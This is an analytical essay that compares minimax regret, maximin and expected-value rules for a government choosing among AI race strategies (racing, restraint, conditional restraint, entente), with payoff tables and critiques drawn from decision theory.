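At a 10 per cent risk of losing control, minimax regret picks conditional restraint, but two other well-known rules pick racing. All three use the same payoffs, so the difference comes entirely from the rules.

Maximin picks the strategy whose lowest payoff is highest. Expected value gives each type of rival a probability and picks the strategy with the highest weighted average payoff:

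expected payoff(a) = sum over s of P(s) × u(a, s)

A government with no idea which type it faces might give each a probability of one third.

| Rule | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Racing | Conditional restraint | Conditional restraint |
| Maximin (lowest payoff) | Racing (70.6) | Racing (64.8) | Entente (53.5) |
| Expected value, equal weights (average payoff) | Racing (77.4) | Racing (71.1) | Conditional restraint (65.0) |

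In these tables, every strategy has its lowest payoff against a determined racer, so maximin in effect assumes the rival is one. Maximin picks racing below a risk of 14.8 per cent and entente above that. It never picks conditional restraint, because joining a race late against a determined racer is always worse than joining at once.

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it could make a chooser act as if completely ignorant, however much evidence came in (quoted in Manski 2019, *Econometrics for Decision Making*). The complaint applies here. Under maximin, a home state with excellent evidence that its rival was cooperative would still have to race at 10 per cent, unless it could rule out a determined racer altogether. If it could, maximin would switch to conditional restraint, whose lowest payoff would then be 74.1.

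Expected value with equal weights differs only narrowly from minimax regret. At a risk of 10 per cent, racing averages 71.1 and conditional restraint 70.2. Conditional restraint overtakes racing at 11.7 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent under minimax regret. At 30 per cent, conditional restraint is well ahead of entente, which comes second with 57.1.

### How likely an opportunist has to be

Racing dominates entente and unconditional restraint at 10 per cent, so only racing and conditional restraint can have the highest expected payoff. Conditional restraint earns 9.3 points more than racing against an opportunist, 5.7 less against a cooperative rival and 6.3 less against a determined racer. It has the higher expected payoff if

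9.3 × P(opportunistic) > 5.7 × P(cooperative) + 6.3 × P(determined racer)

If the other two types are equally likely, the right-hand side is 6 × (1 − P(opportunistic)), and the home state should choose conditional restraint if it thinks the rival is more than about 39 per cent likely to be an opportunist. The split between the other two types hardly changes this threshold, which is 38 per cent if the only alternative to an opportunist is a cooperative rival, and 40 per cent if it is a determined racer.

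The threshold depends much more on the risk. If the other two types are equally likely, the threshold is about 69 per cent at a risk of 2 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, conditional restraint has the highest expected payoff even if the rival is certainly not an opportunist.

Equal weights give the opportunist a probability of 33 per cent, just under the threshold at 10 per cent risk, but that figure depends on how the table divides rivals into types. If an analyst split the opportunist into two types, one bold and one timid, with identical payoffs, four equal weights would put half the probability on opportunists. Conditional restraint would then average 71.2 to racing's 69.5. The split would not affect minimax regret, because it only duplicates a column.

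### Removing a strategy that nobody would choose

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret might pick one option from a list of four, then a different one after somebody removed an option it had not picked. Chernoff thought this a very serious fault because an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

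It can happen with the four AI strategies. Suppose the risk is 30 per cent and f, the home state's chance of winning a race it joins late, is 20 per cent instead of 50. Conditional restraint is then worth 30.8 against a determined racer and 68.6 against an opportunist, while all the other payoffs stay the same.

| Maximum regret at p = 30%, f = 20% | All four strategies | Without conditional restraint | Racing and entente only |
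|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18.2 | **14.9** | 3.1 |
| Unconditional restraint | 47.6 | 32.5 | |
| Conditional restraint | 22.7 | | |
| Entente | **15.7** | 15.7 | **0.8** |

With all four strategies on the list, the rule picks entente. Conditional restraint comes third, yet removing it makes racing the choice.

This happens because conditional restraint is the best reply to an opportunist. Racing scores 50.4 against that rival, so its regret is 18.2 while conditional restraint is available. Without conditional restraint, the best reply is entente, at 53.5, and racing's regret falls to 3.1. Racing's largest regret is then against a cooperative rival, where unconditional restraint beats it by 14.9 points and beats entente by 15.7. Removing unconditional restraint as well returns the choice to entente.

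Whoever controls the list of strategies can therefore change the choice without changing any payoffs. An official who wanted to race could dismiss conditional restraint as unrealistic but keep unconditional restraint. This would seem to give the other side a fair hearing, but racing would have the lowest maximum regret only because unconditional restraint was still in the table. One safeguard is to recalculate the table with each rejected strategy removed. With the base values, the choices at 2, 10 and 30 per cent stay the same whether one or two rejected strategies are removed.

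Adding an option can have the same effect. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable second option can make the first option the minimax regret choice. The added option does extremely well in that scenario and badly in all the others, so the rule never picks it.

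Adding the sabotage strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend could change which strategy minimax regret selects, even though the rule would not select sabotage itself. Suppose sabotage were worth 70 against a determined racer and only 20 against the other two types, because it would start a needless conflict. At 10 per cent risk, its maximum regret would be 63.7. Including it would raise the maximum regret of conditional restraint from 6.3 to 11.5 and leave racing's at 9.3, so the rule would select racing.

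The proof lets the new option have any payoff, but payoffs here cannot exceed 100, so a manipulator can do less by adding an option. At 30 per cent risk, for example, unconditional restraint is the best reply to a cooperative rival, but no added row could make it the minimax regret choice.

### Whether the objection is fatal

Maximin avoids Chernoff's objection because adding or removing strategies doesn't change the lowest payoffs of the others. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, make the same point about a version of maximin that uses a range of probabilities. Expected value avoids the objection too. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, a rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets can avoid it only if the rule is equivalent to maximizing expected value with some fixed set of probabilities. A government that wants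 to compare regrets without assigning probabilities therefore can't avoid the objection.

The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether it is a problem for a choice between two options to depend on what else is available. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the chooser's aims or values. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss two of Sen's examples. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because the second offer reveals something about the host.

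The AI tables have a counterpart to the tea example, because conditional restraint needs a rival that will admit inspectors. If that option dropped off the list because the rival had refused them, the refusal would be evidence that the rival was a determined racer, and the home state could reasonably change its mind. But the best reply to a determined racer at 30 per cent risk is entente, and in the example above the rule switches from entente to racing. Sen's argument shows that a choice can sensibly depend on which options are listed, but it does not justify this switch or excuse an official who simply crosses out a row.

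Manski's defence is more practical. Chernoff never explained why a reasonable rule must ignore rejected options, and Manski thinks that breaking this requirement matters only if it makes the chooser worse off. When minimax regret picks a single option, that option is never dominated. In the deleted-strategy example, neither racing nor entente dominates the other, and picking the wrong one loses at most 3.1 points. This defence works well if the list of options was drawn up honestly. It is weaker in the sabotage example, where the added row leads the home state to race and could lose it 9.3 points against an opportunist.

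The economist Jörg Stoye has worked out which requirements the rule does satisfy. As Anderson and Zachary summarize them, Stoye gives eight axioms that together single out minimax regret. One of them is a weaker form of Chernoff's requirement. A new option may not change the choice, unless the chooser picks it, if some existing option is at least as good in every scenario. (The matching option can differ from one scenario to the next.)

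This weaker requirement helps in checking a list of strategies, because a strategy can distort the choice among the others only if it is the sole best reply to at least one type of rival. Only strategies of that kind need their inclusion defended. The dominated rows in the 10 per cent table, entente and unconditional restraint, therefore cannot distort the choice. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats sensitivity to the list as the behavioural sign that someone sees the situation as ambiguous. On that view, Chernoff is objecting to a feature of choosing without settled probabilities.

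### What planners have found

Minimax regret is popular with planners of long-lived infrastructure, who sometimes call it "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary, who study its use in planning electricity supply, say it appeals because it needs no probabilities and because its clear procedure protects a public body from the suspicion of favouring one firm.

They also find that minimax regret performs better than maximin on random problems. With three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average cost is about 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost would reduce this to 0.325, so in this simple setting minimax regret does only slightly worse by ignoring the probabilities.

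Their main worry is that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios. When planners set a single quantity, such as how much capacity to build, two scenarios normally determine the answer, however many others they have studied. Similarly, the choice in the 10 per cent table depends on racing's regret against an opportunist and conditional restraint's regret against a determined racer, and deleting the cooperative rival would not change it.

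Anderson and Zachary also construct an example in which no set of probabilities would make the minimax regret choice the best one on average. The base-case choices do not have this problem. For example, conditional restraint at 10 per cent is the best choice for anyone who thinks the rival is more than about 40 per cent likely to be an opportunist.

Minimax regret can also give circular results when a committee compares options two at a time, so that the first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. This happens with the AI strategies when the risk is 20 per cent and f is 37 per cent.

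| Pair compared | Maximum regrets | Preferred strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Racing and entente | 1.1 and 3.9 | Racing |
| Entente and conditional restraint | 12.7 and 13.9 | Entente |
| Conditional restraint and racing | 12.9 and 13.7 | Conditional restraint |

If a committee compared two strategies and then compared the winner with the third, it could end up with any of them, depending on which pair it compared first. Comparing all four strategies at once gives entente.

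One remedy is to measure regret from the median payoff in each column instead of the best payoff, because an extreme new option changes the median much less. The proof about adding an option does not work for this version. With the base values, this version picks racing at 10 per cent and conditional restraint at 30 per cent, the same choices as expected value with equal weights.

### Sticking to a plan when evidence arrives

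A government will revise its AI strategy as it receives intelligence about its rival and learns more about the technology, so it needs a plan for how to respond. A plan is dynamically consistent if the government still wants to follow it when the evidence comes in.

Minimax regret plans can fail this test badly. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, discuss an example, due to Stoye, in which a trial gives 1,000 people an old treatment and 100 people a new one. The old treatment succeeds 55 per cent of the time and the new one 99 per cent. A minimax regret rule fixed before the trial would choose the old treatment. It scores each treatment by its success rate above one half, multiplied by the number of people who received it, which gives

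1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 50 for the old treatment
100 × (0.99 − 0.5) = 49 for the new one

Hardly anyone who saw the results would follow the rule. Lim and Park show that it would make sense only to someone certain that the two success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, but the trial found a difference of 44 points.

The AI table can produce the same kind of conflict. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, and the home state will soon receive an intelligence report on whether its rival is a determined racer. Whatever the rival's type, the report is right 80 per cent of the time. The home state can ignore the report, or plan to race if the report identifies a determined racer and choose conditional restraint otherwise.

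| Plan | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always race | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 9.3 |
| Always choose conditional restraint | 5.7 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Follow the report | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | **4.6** |

Under minimax regret, the government's best plan before seeing the report is to follow it. Suppose the report then identifies the rival as a determined racer. The report could be wrong, so all three types remain possible. The recalculated regret table is therefore the same as before, and the government should choose conditional restraint. Applying the same rule after receiving the evidence has led the government to abandon its plan to race on that evidence.

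A government could bind itself in advance, for example by writing the response into law, but a later government might repeal the law. Lim and Park propose changing the decision rule instead. Beforehand, the decision maker states how likely each piece of evidence is and decides which possibilities to take seriously if it appears. If the home state had resolved to treat its rival as a determined racer after such a report, it would race as planned. A government may find it easier to say how often its intelligence agencies raise an alarm than to say how likely each type of rival is.

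*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) offers another solution, giving each possibility a weight and adjusting it as evidence arrives. In the example, the report is four times as likely if the rival is a determined racer as it is if the rival is not, so the regrets against the other two types count for only a quarter as much. The largest weighted regret is then 2.3 for racing and 6.3 for conditional restraint, so the home state races. Under the same method, it would have chosen conditional restraint if it had received a report that the rival was not a determined racer. The weights make the choice depend on the evidence, but they also require the government to judge how reliable that evidence is.

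### When every option is terrible

Regret compares strategies only with one another, so a strategy can have low regret even when every option is very bad. If p were 60 per cent, entente would have zero regret against a determined racer because every other strategy would do worse, yet it would still carry a 45 per cent chance of losing control. Someone who read only the regret table would miss that risk and might not look for a better strategy than the four listed. A regret table should therefore always appear beside the payoffs used to calculate it.

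Considering only the worst payoffs causes a different problem. Suppose the 10 per cent table had a fourth column, in which a third country lost control of its AI whatever the home state did. In that column, every strategy is worth 5 except entente, which is worth 6. Maximin would choose entente because of that single point, even though racing is better in each of the other columns. Minimax regret would not change its choice, because no strategy could lose more than one point in the new column. Puppe and Schlag show that if payoffs in some scenarios are always lower than in all the others, ignoring the bad scenarios is consistent with the axioms usually given for maximin.

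The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to argue for principles of justice, thought it suited only situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the rejected options. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, applied these conditions to environmental catastrophes and added that the threat must be realistic. A worst-case rule therefore makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than another's and avoiding it requires giving up little.

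That is a strong argument against unconditional restraint. At 10 per cent, its lowest payoff is 27, compared with 58.5 for conditional restraint, and a state that switches to conditional restraint loses only 2 points against a cooperative rival. The argument for racing over conditional restraint is much weaker, because racing raises the lowest payoff by only 6.3 points and lowers the payoff against an opportunist by 9.3.

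These payoffs are averages, though, and someone worried about catastrophe might look directly at the chance of losing control. The table below gives that chance when p is 10 per cent. It leaves out any danger during a truce, which R already includes.

| Chance of losing control | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Unconditional restraint | 0% | 10% | 10% |
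| Conditional restraint | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Entente | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

Conditional restraint is never more dangerous than racing by this measure, and it is much safer against two of the three types. In this table, a state would therefore have reason to prefer racing to conditional restraint only if it cared about winning, or about not losing to the rival, as well as about avoiding loss of control. Entente has the lowest worst-case risk, but only on the assumption that the coalition would be more careful than a lone racer. If k were 1, all four strategies would have a worst-case risk of 10 per cent.

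### Using rough probabilities

The most practical objection to minimax regret is that a government usually knows something about its rival and ought to use it. If its intelligence agencies had good reason to think the rival was no more than 20 per cent likely to be an opportunist, choosing conditional restraint at 10 per cent risk would mean ignoring their assessment. The government should race in that case, because racing has a clearly higher expected value.

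That advice holds only if the probabilities are credible. Analysts are under pressure to give exact figures. Manski warns of "dueling certitudes", in which experts reach contradictory conclusions from different, unsupported assumptions. If one agency put the chance of an opportunist at 30 per cent and another at 50 per cent, they would recommend opposite strategies at 10 per cent risk. China's public behaviour so far fits more than one type of rival, so it could hardly show which agency was right.

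A government can also use a range of probabilities and pick the strategy whose largest expected regret across that range is smallest. Suppose it thinks the chance of an opportunist is between 20 and 60 per cent and the other two types are equally likely. At 10 per cent risk, racing's expected regret is largest at the top of the range, where it is 0.6 × 9.3, or 5.6. Conditional restraint's is largest at the bottom, where it is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8, so the government would choose conditional restraint. If it lowered the top of the range to 50 per cent, racing's largest expected regret would fall to 4.65 and the government would choose racing.

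Some governments might be willing only to rank the types by likelihood, which Anderson and Zachary's framework also allows. If the home state said only that an opportunist was at least as likely as either of the other types, the largest expected regret would be 9.3 for racing and 4 for conditional restraint.

At 30 per cent risk, much vaguer judgements are enough. Conditional restraint has the highest expected payoff as long as the home state thinks the rival is less than about 63 per cent likely to be a determined racer and less than about 92 per cent likely to be cooperative. A government that isn't confident both probabilities are below these limits can still use minimax regret, which also selects conditional restraint.
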